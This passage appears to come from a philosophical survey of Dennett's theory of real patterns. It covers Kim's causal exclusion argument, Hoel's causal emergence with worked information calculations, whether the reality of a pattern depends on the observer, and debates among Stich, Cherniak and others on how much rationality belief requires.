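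These replies address the two definitions but not the question of objects. Haugeland's own answer was that objects exist only for those who hold things to standards. A piece of wood is a rook because chess players insist that it move as a rook. If it moved diagonally, they would object to the move or decide that the piece was not a rook. Dennett took Haugeland to imply that nothing exists "for" an animal without social norms. He thought this got the order wrong, because social norms could develop only among creatures that already tended to avoid error.

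Ladyman's idea of triangulation, that a real object shows up in more than one way, is a more promising supplement to the criterion. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale geological and fossil evidence, but they accepted them only after studying the magnetism of the ocean floor. Jean Perrin helped convince the last doubters about atoms by showing that very different experiments gave matching counts of them. The bars in frame D appear in only one set of data, and so do gliders. This difference is a good reason to take plates and atoms more seriously as objects than bars. Triangulation doesn't settle exactly where one object ends and the next begins, and for many objects, such as storms, there may be no exact answer.

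### Kim's exclusion argument

The metaphysician Jaegwon Kim complained to Dennett that he kept giving examples without stating the theory that accounted for them. Dennett answered that he would feel obliged to state one when the professionals had agreed about smiles, haircuts and centres of gravity. But a reply to Kim's best-known argument is hard to postpone in this way, because the argument threatens to leave patterns with no causal role. Suppose a woman walks into a restaurant because she believes that lunch is free.

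1. Her belief is not identical to the state of her brain, since someone in a different brain state could share it.
2. But the belief depends entirely on her brain state. She could not have lacked it if everything physical had been the same.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Her walking in is a physical event, and her brain state was sufficient for it in the circumstances.
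4. No event has two separate sufficient causes, except in cases like that of a man whom two bullets hit at the same instant, when either would have killed him.
5. The belief and the brain state are not like the two bullets, because the belief is there only thanks to the brain state.
6. So the brain state caused her to walk in, and the belief did not.

(In this simple form, the second step treats her surroundings as fixed. Dennett's vending machine in Panama is a reminder that what a state is about can depend on them.)

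To avoid concluding that beliefs cause nothing, Kim proposed giving up the first step, at least for beliefs and desires, and identifying each one with the physical state that plays its causal role. Dennett can't easily do this, because he denies that every belief has a matching state in the brain. He also has to explain how a belief could cause the woman to walk in if it is a pattern in her behaviour, since her walking in is part of that pattern and a pattern can't cause its own parts. He can reply that the pattern is in what she is disposed to do, and that she had the disposition before she reached the door.

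The same reasoning seems to apply to pressure, herbivores and phonons. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003), Ned Block asked what would happen if physics had no lowest level. Each level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and there might be no causation anywhere. Kim thought he could stop this by identifying large things with arrangements of their parts, but Wallace thinks such identities fail for fluids and phonons.

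### The sign and the black boxes

Dennett replied with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign, whose effect depends on its meaning and hardly at all on its lettering. He thinks philosophers who deny that such regularities are causal have taken too narrow a notion of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

The example doesn't refute Kim by itself. It compares crowds, whereas Kim's argument is about one woman on one occasion. He could accept the results of the experiment and still say that a brain state moved each person through the door.

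*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) gives a more developed example. A wire connects two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* always makes a green light flash. Scientists studying the boxes find that each press sends a different string of pulses down the wire. They can trace how any given string makes the red light flash, but they cannot find anything common to all the strings that do. The explanation is that each box contains a computer with a large store of facts. Button *a* sends a sentence that the first computer counts as true, and *b* sends one that it counts as false. The second computer translates the sentence, checks it against its own store and flashes the red light for "true" or the green light for "false".

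A complete physical account of each flash would not explain why all the *a* strings lead to red. This is a strong argument that explanations in terms of meaning are indispensable. Kim could still reply that an indispensable explanation need not name an additional cause, so the dispute depends on what a cause is.

### Causes as difference-makers

Christian List and Peter Menzies answered this question in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). On their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect, which means that the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not. To test the second condition, one considers what would have happened with the smallest change that removes the cause.

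The woman's belief passes both tests, because she walks in if she has it and walks past if she doesn't. Her exact brain state passes only the first. If one nerve cell had fired a thousandth of a second later, her brain would have been in a different state, but she would still have believed that lunch was free and walked in. So the belief, not the exact brain state, made the difference to whether she walked in. Kim's fourth step now works in the opposite direction, and the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

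List and Menzies show that this depends on the case. The belief excludes the exact brain state as a cause only if the woman would still have acted after small changes in how her brain realised the belief. If the slightest change would have kept her outside, the belief and the brain state would both have made a difference. Which level the causes are at is therefore partly an empirical question.

Kim used "cause" differently, to mean what produces an effect. In his sense, the signals in the woman's nerves caused her legs to move, whatever would have happened otherwise. But when engineers say that high pressure made a boiler explode, they mean that the boiler would have survived at a lower pressure, not that the molecules had to be exactly where they were. Experiments in psychology and medicine usually test for causes in the engineers' sense too. If pressure is a cause even though it depends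 on molecules, the fact that beliefs depend on brain states is no reason to deny that beliefs are causes.

A better reply for a defender of Kim is to choose a less exact brain state. Suppose we group all the brain states in which the woman would believe that lunch is free. Being in one of these states passes both tests as easily as the belief does. If neuroscientists could say briefly what the states have in common, we would be tempted to identify the belief with that shared property, as Kim recommended, which would leave only one cause. If they could only list the states, their list would be like the list of particle arrangements that picks out the herbivores, and nobody could say which states belonged on it without using the concept of belief.

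### Can a coarser description contain more causation?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that higher levels can have more causal power than lower ones, and that the difference is measurable. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced this idea, called causal emergence, in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (2013).

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, possibly the one it is already in. From the fourth, it always stays put. An experimenter puts the system into each state equally often and records the next state. Effective information is how much, on average, knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one.

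Before we know the experimenter's choice, all four next states are equally likely, so identifying one takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the experimenter chose one of the first three states, three next states remain possible. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so we have gained 0.415 bits. If the experimenter chose the fourth state, we know exactly what comes next and have gained the full 2 bits. The average is:

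(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

We can merge the first three states into one, called A, and call the fourth B. The system then always stays in the state it starts in. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, the choice determines which of two equally likely states comes next, so the effective information is 1 bit. The simpler description has higher effective information because merging the states removed the randomness.

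The objection is that the experimenter has carried out two different experiments. With four equally weighted states, the system started in the first three states 75% of the time. With two states, it started in A only 50% of the time. Described in full detail, the second experiment gives the first three states a weight of 1/6 each and the fourth a weight of 1/2. Choosing any of the four then provides exactly 1 bit about the next state, the same as in the merged description. If we instead give A a weight of 75% and B a weight of 25%, the merged description scores 0.81 bits, so the gain comes entirely from the change in weights.

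In every system of this kind, if the weights carry over from the detailed description, merging states can never increase the information that the starting state provides about the next one. Hoel can reply that an experimenter at each level should weight the options at that level equally, so that the result reflects how the system works and not which states happen to be common. That is a sensible way to study one level, but it makes comparisons between two levels hard to interpret.

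In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revised the theory to divide causation among several levels, rather than look for the single level with the most effective information, as he did in the first version. Each level's score is its determinism plus its specificity, minus 1, where both quantities range from 0 to 1. Determinism is how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and specificity is how far different states lead to different next states.

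With equal weights, the four-state description has a determinism of 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.41. Merging two of the three random states raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. The four-state level therefore accounts for 0.41 of the total causal contribution, and the two merges add 0.17 and 0.42.

These scores are less sensitive to the weights. If A has the same total weight as B in both descriptions, the four-state description scores 0.5 and the merged one still scores 1. But the starting state provides exactly 1 bit about the next state in both descriptions. The scores differ because the theory divides this by the most each description could provide, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. Hoel wanted to show that higher levels add something beyond compression. In this example, the merged description's advantage is that it conveys the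 same information about what happens next with fewer states, which is very close to compression.

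## Does the reality of a pattern depend on the observer?

A shorter description is useful to someone who has to remember it or calculate with it, which raises the question of whether patterns would exist if nobody needed them. Dennett seems to give two answers. He holds that a pattern is real if a short enough description exists, even if nobody can find it. But he also writes that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", and that the choice between two interpretations of Ella is up to the observer.

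Observers differ in how much error they accept, what they can perceive and work out, and what they want to know. These differences clearly affect which patterns people use, but it is less clear that they affect which patterns exist.

### Jones and Brown bet on dots

Before Jones and Brown interpret Ella, Dennett has them bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a bar code pattern, as in frame E, and expects to be wrong 33% of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is longer but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is mere appearance. Jones replies that if his pattern were an illusion, he would be losing money on his bets.

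If each man bets a dollar at even odds on each of 900 dots, Jones should win 603 bets and lose 297, for a profit of $306. Brown should win 855 and lose 45, for a profit of $810. But Jones may be able to bet more often. If he needs one second per bet and Brown needs ten, Jones makes $1,224 an hour and Brown $324.

Their descriptions of the data can also be compared. For one frame, Jones's exceptions take about 823 bits and Brown's about 258. Brown's total is therefore shorter if his rule takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Suppose it takes 2,000 bits more:

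| Frames | Jones's exceptions (bits) | Brown's exceptions plus 2,000 bits | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 823 | 2,258 | Jones |
| 3 | 2,470 | 2,773 | Jones |
| 4 | 3,294 | 3,031 | Brown |
| 10 | 8,234 | 4,578 | Brown |

Brown has to state his rule only once, but it saves about 0.63 bits on every dot. However long the rule is, his description will eventually be shorter than Jones's, as long as the rule keeps working. The only remaining advantage of Jones's shorter rule is then that it takes less time and memory to use. Dennett mentions that the choice may also depend on how dangerous errors are, but that favours Brown.

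None of this makes Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Brown's rule predicts where bar code will break down, so it builds on bar code. Someone who refuses to accept more than 20% error will not use Jones's pattern, but the pattern will still compress the data just as much. McAllister suggests that Dennett may have made the reality of a pattern relative to an observer's tolerance for noise. The example gives no reason to make it relative, since tolerance affects only which pattern someone uses.

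The dots also differ from the case of Ella, where each man won about half of the disagreements and so neither had a reason to defer to the other. If Brown's errors on the dots fall at random, he and Jones will disagree about roughly 312 of the 900 dots, and Brown will be right about 282 of those, so Jones would do well to ask Brown before betting.

### What the observer already knows

People often miss patterns that are in plain sight. Dennett cites the finding that expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are on random squares. Novices see the same boards but find both equally hard, because they lack the training to notice the patterns in the real position.

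Dennett also imagines printing frame B, which has 10% noise, as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots. He exaggerates when he suggests that people could hardly tell these digits from a random series, because about 122 of the 225 digits would be F (four black dots) or 0 (four white dots), compared with about 28 in a random series. But few people would see five bars in the digits, and he is right that the bars would still be there.

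Knowledge can help someone notice a pattern, and it can also shorten the description they need. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the example of a recorded conversation, which takes fewer bits to describe to someone who already has a library of speech statistics. Similarly, "White plays well" is a useful message to a chess player, but a Martian would first need an account of good chess. A single game could therefore contain a pattern for the chess player, even though using that pattern would save no bits if the description also had to explain good chess.

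The choice of language can also change the length of a description, but by at most a fixed number of bits. Millhouse (2018) explains in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that this limit exists because the sender can always begin with a description of the reference machine (the simple computer for which the original message was written), which works as a translation program.

Suppose the translation program is 2,000 bits long. At 1% noise, bar code saves 0.92 bits per dot, which offsets the program's length after about 2,200 dots. At 33% noise it saves only 0.085 bits per dot, so this takes about 23,500 dots, or 26 frames.

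Suñé and Martínez suggest using a very small reference machine, which would have little room for a built-in bias toward particular patterns. This helps, but small machines also differ, so a pattern that saves only a few bits may count as real on one and not on another. In such cases, the reality of a pattern depends on the choice of machine. This hardly threatens the claim that people have beliefs, because the same few concepts help to predict thousands of their actions, but it could matter for a wish that someone acted on only once.

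### Information for limited observers

A short description can also be useless because it takes too long to work out. Suppose someone multiplies two huge primes and publishes the 600-digit product. The product determines the smaller prime, and therefore whether that prime ends in 1 or 3 rather than in 7 or 9. By Shannon's measure, the product provides the full one bit of information about which it is. But people who can't factor the product can presumably only guess.

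Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure for such cases in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start from the set of prediction rules, V, that a given observer is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the average number of bits it takes to encode Y with the best rule in V that ignores X, and H(Y | X) is the average with the best rule in V that uses X. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's measure. If V contains no rule that can factor large numbers, the 600-digit number provides almost no usable information about the prime. Calculation can create usable information. Once someone publishes the factors, the usable information rises to one bit, although by Shannon's measure the factors add no information beyond the number itself.

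Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity measures how much structure a limited observer can learn. They pair it with time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable to that observer. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This explains why the large version of frame F, with its pseudo-random noise, has a pattern for an observer with time to try every possible starting number, while every other observer is right to treat it as noise.

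Both measures depend on an observer's resources, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, whether a bridge will hold depends on the weight of the lorry, but it is still a matter of fact. One could state the same facts by saying either that frame F contains a pattern that most observers can't use, as Dennett's criterion implies, or that it contains a pattern only relative to some observers.

### Perception as a search for patterns

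Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that perceiving is a way of extracting real patterns from sensory data. He counts the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its errors, as with the bar-code frames.

His example is the series 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes two bits to state, if one ignores the instruction to repeat, but gets ten digits wrong. At one bit per error, the total is 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of ten. Copying out the series takes 16. (Gładziejewski does not mention the best model of this kind, which repeats "01101110" twice. It takes eight bits and makes no errors.)

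With the best codes, the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable one. Suppose one model has a probability of 1/8 before the data come in and gives the data a probability of 1/1,024. Its total description takes 3 + 10 = 13 bits. A second model has a prior probability of 1/64 and gives the data a probability of 1/16, so its total description takes 6 + 4 = 10 bits. The second description is three bits shorter, so the second model is 2³, or eight, times as probable as the first.

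According to predictive processing, a theory Dennett endorsed late in his career, the brain approximates this calculation by predicting its sensory input and revising its model when the predictions fail. Seeing a door means expecting certain shapes from different angles, a certain sound when you knock and a certain resistance when you push. Evolution and learning have shaped which models a brain can build, so human needs influence which patterns people find. But Gładziejewski argues that people can't choose what is there, because the regularity has to be in the signal.

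He accepts that if a computer fed a brain in a vat exactly the signals your senses send to your brain, the brain in the vat would find the same patterns, so its virtual door would be as real as your door. This follows if a door is a pattern in one person's sensory data. But two people who look at a door from opposite sides receive different data, and they would still say there is one door between them. It seems better to treat the pattern in each person's data as evidence of the door than as the door itself.

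### What the observer wants to know

People's interests affect which data they collect and how much detail they keep. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird hunts insects one by one, while an anteater averages over the area where there are ants. The ants are still separate insects, even though the anteater has no need to count them.

The same data can contain several patterns. McAllister describes measurements of the height of the sea's surface. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's gravity is uneven. It is also about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local conditions such as currents and winds. Someone who studies currents will subtract the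 two larger patterns from the data, but those patterns are still present in the sea.

Scientists may also want only part of the order in their data. Suñé and Martínez mention CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the letter C followed by G is unusually common. Biologists can study where these stretches are even though knowing this would not let them reconstruct a genome.

An observer's interests raise a harder problem when the same word could refer to either of two patterns. On Dennett's account, both interpretations of Ella describe real patterns, and preferring Brown's for practical reasons would not affect whether either pattern exists. But it would determine whether we say she intended to kill herself, and most people would not think her intentions were up to her interpreters.

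### If any pattern is real, are all of them?

McAllister argues that observers choose among patterns that are equally real. He defines a pattern as anything one can subtract from a set of data, leaving a remainder that one calls noise. Suppose the temperature at noon on three days is 12, 15 and 11 degrees. One can split these numbers into a steady 10, 10, 10 and a remainder of 2, 5, 1. One can also split them into 3, 1, 4, the first digits of pi, and a remainder of 9, 14, 7. One can split the data in infinitely many ways, so anyone who thinks that only some patterns correspond to structures in the world needs a way to tell which ones do.

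He rejects successful prediction as a test of whether a pattern is real. If a pattern fits new data with more noise than it fitted the old data, he says, we should raise our estimate of the noise. Any limit on acceptable noise would be a convention. He also imagines a final set of data that contains every observation scientists will ever make. Nothing would be left to predict, and the order in which people happened to collect the data could not determine which patterns in it were real.

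His positive argument is that the world causes all of the data, so each part must have causes in the world. Scientists often find evidence in what others have called noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their records. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the 20th century.

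The ozone example shows that noise can contain a pattern nobody had looked for, but not that every way of dividing up the data has a cause behind it. A £50 restaurant bill can be split into £17.31 and £32.69 even if nothing on the menu has either price. The meal determines the total, and once someone picks the first number, arithmetic determines the second. Similarly, the weather caused the temperatures, but there need not be anything in the weather that produced 3, 1, 4.

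There is also a limit on noise that is not set by convention. If black and white dots are equally likely, a rule that is wrong half the time does no better than tossing a coin. One could also test prediction without future data, by finding a rule in one half of McAllister's final data set and trying it on the other half, regardless of which half was collected first.

Petersen's *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* answers an earlier version of McAllister's argument by requiring a pattern to shorten the description of the data even when the noise is counted. Almost all of McAllister's splits fail this test. If someone picks one of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames at random and calls it the pattern in frame D, describing the chosen frame will take about 900 bits, and listing the dots where it differs from D will take about 900 more.

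Many patterns can still pass. A long record of temperatures contains a daily cycle and a yearly one, and each can help to compress what the other leaves as noise. Petersen regards both as parts of the whole truth, and he measures how much two such patterns overlap. Suppose the daily cycle provides 100 bits of information about the best overall explanation of the record, and the yearly cycle provides 60. If together they provide 130, the overlap is:

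(100 + 60 − 130) / 60 = 0.5

If the daily and yearly cycles together provided 160 bits, the score would be 0, and they would complement each other perfectly. If they provided only 100, the score would be 1, and the yearly cycle would add nothing to the daily one. By this measure, bar code adds nothing to Brown's rule if the rule already includes it, though Jones may still prefer bar code because it is shorter.

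McAllister could reply that compression is a fact about data, whereas he is asking which patterns correspond to structures in the world. But if every pattern corresponds to such a structure, calling beliefs real patterns no longer distinguishes them from the patterns that astrologers see.

### The price of a complicated interpretation

Even a pattern that predicts well may owe its success to the person interpreting the data. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical object runs every computer program. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) explains the argument. A rock in the sun passes through a huge number of different physical states. Someone could label the first of these as the first step of a strong chess program, the next as the second step, and so on to the end of a game. The labelling requires only that the rock have enough states, and under it the rock counts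 as running the program.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes ranking such interpretations by the length of the shortest program that carries out each one. *Really Real Patterns* (2021) extends the idea to patterns in general. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In a passage reproduced by Geometry Matters, Millhouse explains that an interpretation is simpler if the physical states it treats as the same resemble one another and differ from the rest. In a computer chip, for example, any voltage near 0 counts as a 0, and any near 2 or 3 volts as a 1. The states of the rock that supposedly mean "White's queen is in danger" have nothing in common.

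An interpreter could shorten the rock's interpretation by replacing the table of labels with a program that plays the whole chess game itself and uses the rock only to count the steps. The interpretation would then be about as long as the chess program. Millhouse can handle this case because he judges an interpretation's length relative to the complexity of the machine. A real chess computer should need an interpretation much shorter than its program, because its hardware computes the moves, whereas the interpreter's program has to compute them for the rock. Millhouse also requires that an interpretation would still hold if the inputs had been different, and the rock does not respond to an opponent's moves.

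The criterion is less helpful for very simple machines. A thermostat's entire program takes only a few bits to state, so no interpretation could be much shorter. This may partly explain why people find it hard to agree about thermostats.

Ordinary computers constantly move data between memory and disk, so the physical states that store a given number may be scattered and keep changing. David Joslin objected that an interpretation of such a machine would have to be very complicated, even though the machine really does run its programs. Millhouse replies that Joslin exaggerates the complexity, because the computer keeps a record of where the data is, and an interpreter can presumably use that record.

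The Santa Fe Institute describes researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. They found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. If a scan covers 8,000 points, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the task by accident, about eight will match. Such a match seems to save about ten bits, but it takes 13 bits to specify which of the 8,000 points to look at. Counting those 13 bits as part of the interpretation leaves no pattern to explain.

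Counting the length of the interpretation also excludes most of McAllister's patterns, but it does not remove the observer entirely, because that length still depends a little on the language. Millhouse also treats running a program as a matter of degree. Curtis-Trudel notes that none of the general rules proposed against Putnam and Searle has clearly won. He instead accepts that a system computes only relative to a way of labelling its states, and that scientists have good reasons to choose some labels over others. He compares this to Gottlob Frege's point about a pile of playing cards, where the number is 52 if one counts cards and 1 if one counts packs. The observer chooses what to count, but that choice then fixes the correct number for the pile.

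The good reasons Curtis-Trudel mentions include accurate predictions in new situations, which is close to what Dennett and Millhouse want from a pattern. All three have grounds to reject the interpreter who says Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates, since he will need another special explanation for the next thing she does. But Brown's and Jones's interpretations of her could be equally simple, and then a penalty for complexity would not help us choose between them.

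## Must an agent be rational to have beliefs?

Brown and Jones disagree about Ella, but both assume that she mostly does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Anyone who takes the intentional stance has to assume something like this, because otherwise no belief would be a reason to expect one action rather than another. But people forget things, miscalculate and contradict themselves.

In *True Believers*, Dennett starts by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe contradictions. He accepts that this gives everyone infinitely many beliefs, since a predictor needs only the ones that bear on what the person is about to do. But he put off explaining how to lower this standard for real people. Stich argued that Dennett had no good way to lower it.

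### The boy at the lemonade stand

A neighbourhood boy sells Stich a drink and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. This is an ordinary explanation of what the boy did, but it involves a mistake in reasoning that a perfectly rational agent could not make.

We explain many other actions this way. An astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid, even though he could see it through the window. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout so much that he buys and eats it. If people could have only the beliefs and desires that they ought to have, none of these explanations would make sense. Stich adds that psychologists' research on errors in reasoning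 would be incoherent too.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. On the one he calls the hard line, rationality remains the ideal, and irrationality is a breakdown of the intentional stance. If someone sincerely asserts a contradiction, there is no coherent account of what they believe, and we have to turn to the design or physical stance. Stich thinks the intentional stance breaks down only with mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves, and he invents two factory workers to show this.

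Oscar is an engineer who must halt any operation that could cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But showing that the data entailed it requires a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident, so Oscar has an excellent excuse. Otto's simpler job is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. One day it flashes and he does nothing. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect that he had been asleep or had a sinister motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs, so the ideal of perfect rationality can't explain why we find only Otto's story incredible.

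On the soft line, we describe imperfect agents with particular limits on memory and reasoning, then find out which description best predicts a given person. Stich prefers this approach. Dennett had considered it but worried that any permitted level of error would be arbitrary. He compared permitting some error to adding a chess rule that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

### Dennett's reply

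In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, without tying it permanently to the rules of logic or any other method. He denied that being rational means believing every consequence of one's beliefs, and agreed that Oscar's case shows what is wrong with that idea, since people gain new beliefs by working things out. He also denied that it means being perfectly consistent, because someone who tried to root out every inconsistency would have no time for anything else.

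Dennett also filled in the story of the lemonade stand. Suppose the drink costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised, because he believes he gave the right change, and to blush, because he doesn't want to cheat anyone. But he presumably also believes that 25 minus 12 is 13, that a dime and a penny make 11, and that 11 is not 13. Dennett asks how the boy can believe all this and still believe that he gave the right change. If he misread a coin or forgot the price, we can correct the list of his beliefs. But if it was simply a slip, at some point his beliefs and desires can't explain what he did, because he had no reason to do it.

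People can predict slips, even if Dennett is right that a slip has no reason behind it. We expect a child to make more mistakes taking 12 from 25 than taking 5 from 10. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that a chess player may predict that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen has moved. He calls such predictions loose generalisations about human frailty, and says that giving them rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. So he and Stich disagree mainly about how to classify these predictions. On either classification, their success is no evidence that people are rational.

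### Does evolution guarantee rationality?

Another of Dennett's reasons to expect rationality is that natural selection should favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, and false beliefs can be more useful than true ones. An animal that falls ill after eating something may do best to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of it is harmless.

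Suppose one berry in twenty is poisonous, and a poisonous berry does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If a safe berry is worth 1 unit, eating a berry brings an average of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 units, so the animal should avoid them all, although 95% are safe. Stich would say that it falsely believes the berries are poisonous. One could also say that it correctly judges that they aren't worth the risk. Ryan McKay and Dennett defended the second kind of description in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), though they thought that selection had probably favoured some false beliefs, such as people's inflated opinions of themselves. Because the animal's behaviour fits both descriptions, the example doesn't prove that selection favours false beliefs, nor does it give Dennett much support.

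Stich also objects that true beliefs need not come from rational thinking. A person who judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind will usually be right about the birds in his garden, but may be badly wrong about causes of death, because newspapers report murders more than strokes. Natural selection could favour this habit because it works in familiar surroundings, even though it is not a valid way to reason.

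Dennett could avoid both objections by defining rational thinking as whatever natural selection favours. Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, except when they malfunctioned. But we could no longer use logic or decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe. We would first have to study its body, surroundings and history, and the intentional stance was supposed to save us that work.

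### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, looks for a rationality requirement that real people could meet. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. The trick depends on the opponent wanting the photograph, believing that fire would destroy it, and acting accordingly. But the opponent is sometimes forgetful and careless, as everyone is. If beliefs required perfect rationality, Holmes would have to conclude that the opponent had none, and he could not have predicted the opponent's behavior.

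Cherniak argues that no finite creature could be perfectly rational, even with a galaxy's resources and all the time until the universe runs down. The work of checking beliefs for consistency grows quickly with their number. A hundred unrelated statements, each either true or false, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of truth values. A computer that tried a trillion combinations a second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, roughly three times the age of the universe. Other methods are often much faster, but a person has far more than a hundred beliefs.

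A theory of belief that required no rationality would be just as useless to Holmes. Suppose that believing something only meant being willing to assent to it. A man standing below a dam might then believe that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, without ever concluding that it will break. Holmes could not use these beliefs to predict whether the man would run.

Since we do predict people from their beliefs, Cherniak concludes that the requirement we use must lie between perfect rationality and none. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given that set, and make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful. The inferences have to be useful because someone who only ever deduced "p and p" from "p" would be no better at choosing what to do. Cherniak adds that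 the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions, because otherwise a creature that moved at random would eventually satisfy the requirement for any set of beliefs.

If belief required perfect rationality, no human being would literally believe anything, and beliefs could at most be useful myths. Cherniak thinks this requirement is one source of the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction. A requirement of only minimal rationality allows beliefs to be real.

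But "some" is a vague basis for predictions, and it doesn't distinguish Oscar from Otto. Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences* therefore calls for a theory of which inferences a given agent will make. Little of that theory would apply to every possible agent, because although an agent has to be able to make some inferences, there may be no particular inference that all agents must be able to make. Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* adds that one can't judge how rational someone's actions are without knowing how their memory divides their beliefs into compartments. Knowing this would help us judge the astronaut, who knew about the asteroid but did not think of it while setting the controls.

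### Could a believer be completely irrational?

Psychologists have found that people often break simple rules of logic and probability. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels give the example of Peter Wason's selection task in *Delusions and Madmen*. People see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. The right answer is A and 2, since an A on the back of the 2 would break the rule. Most people choose the A but miss the 2, and many turn over the 1, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

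In the other experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They could not be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

These results count against any theory on which believers must be perfectly rational. But people do much better at the selection task when somebody might be cheating on the rule, as with a minimum drinking age. As Smithies and colleagues point out, even the psychologists who are most pessimistic about human reasoning accept that it often gives good answers. So the experiments do not refute Cherniak's requirement, or the similar one that the philosopher David Lewis defended. Lewis thought the word "belief" gets its meaning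 from folk psychology, as "gluon" does from particle physics. Folk psychology credits people with some rationality, so on his view a state that played no part in even modestly rational thought or action would not be a belief.

Smithies and colleagues reject even this requirement. They argue that irrationality ranges by degrees from the ordinary to the extreme, and that we can conceive of believers with no rationality at all. They borrow Lewis's example of a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics. Lewis could say that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays pain's usual role in other people. So they imagine a whole community whose beliefs are as disordered as the madman's pain, with no normal majority to compare them with. Smithies and colleagues say we can still make sense of these people having beliefs,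 because we know our own beliefs from the inside, as feelings of conviction.

This is most persuasive for conscious beliefs. A man might feel certain that the dam will break, and want to live, yet stay where he is. It is less persuasive for the belief that the Atlantic is wider than a bathtub, which most people hold without ever feeling anything about it. If such a belief also led to no sensible inferences or actions, it is hard to see what having it would consist of.

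### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich proposes doing without a standard of rationality. On his view, saying that a woman believes it is raining means that she is in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "it is raining". One way two states can be similar is in the inferences they lead to. We find it easy to attribute beliefs to the boy at the lemonade stand because we make mistakes like his, and hard to attribute them to Otto because we don't make mistakes like Otto's.

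This also avoids some obscure questions that Dennett's theory seems to need answered. Stich asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to its right or only that there is some food there. He doubts that anyone knows what such questions mean.

Similarity is a matter of degree, which Stich thinks is an advantage. In Dennett's example, Jacques shoots a Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but Dennett doubts that they share any single inner state. Stich answers that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

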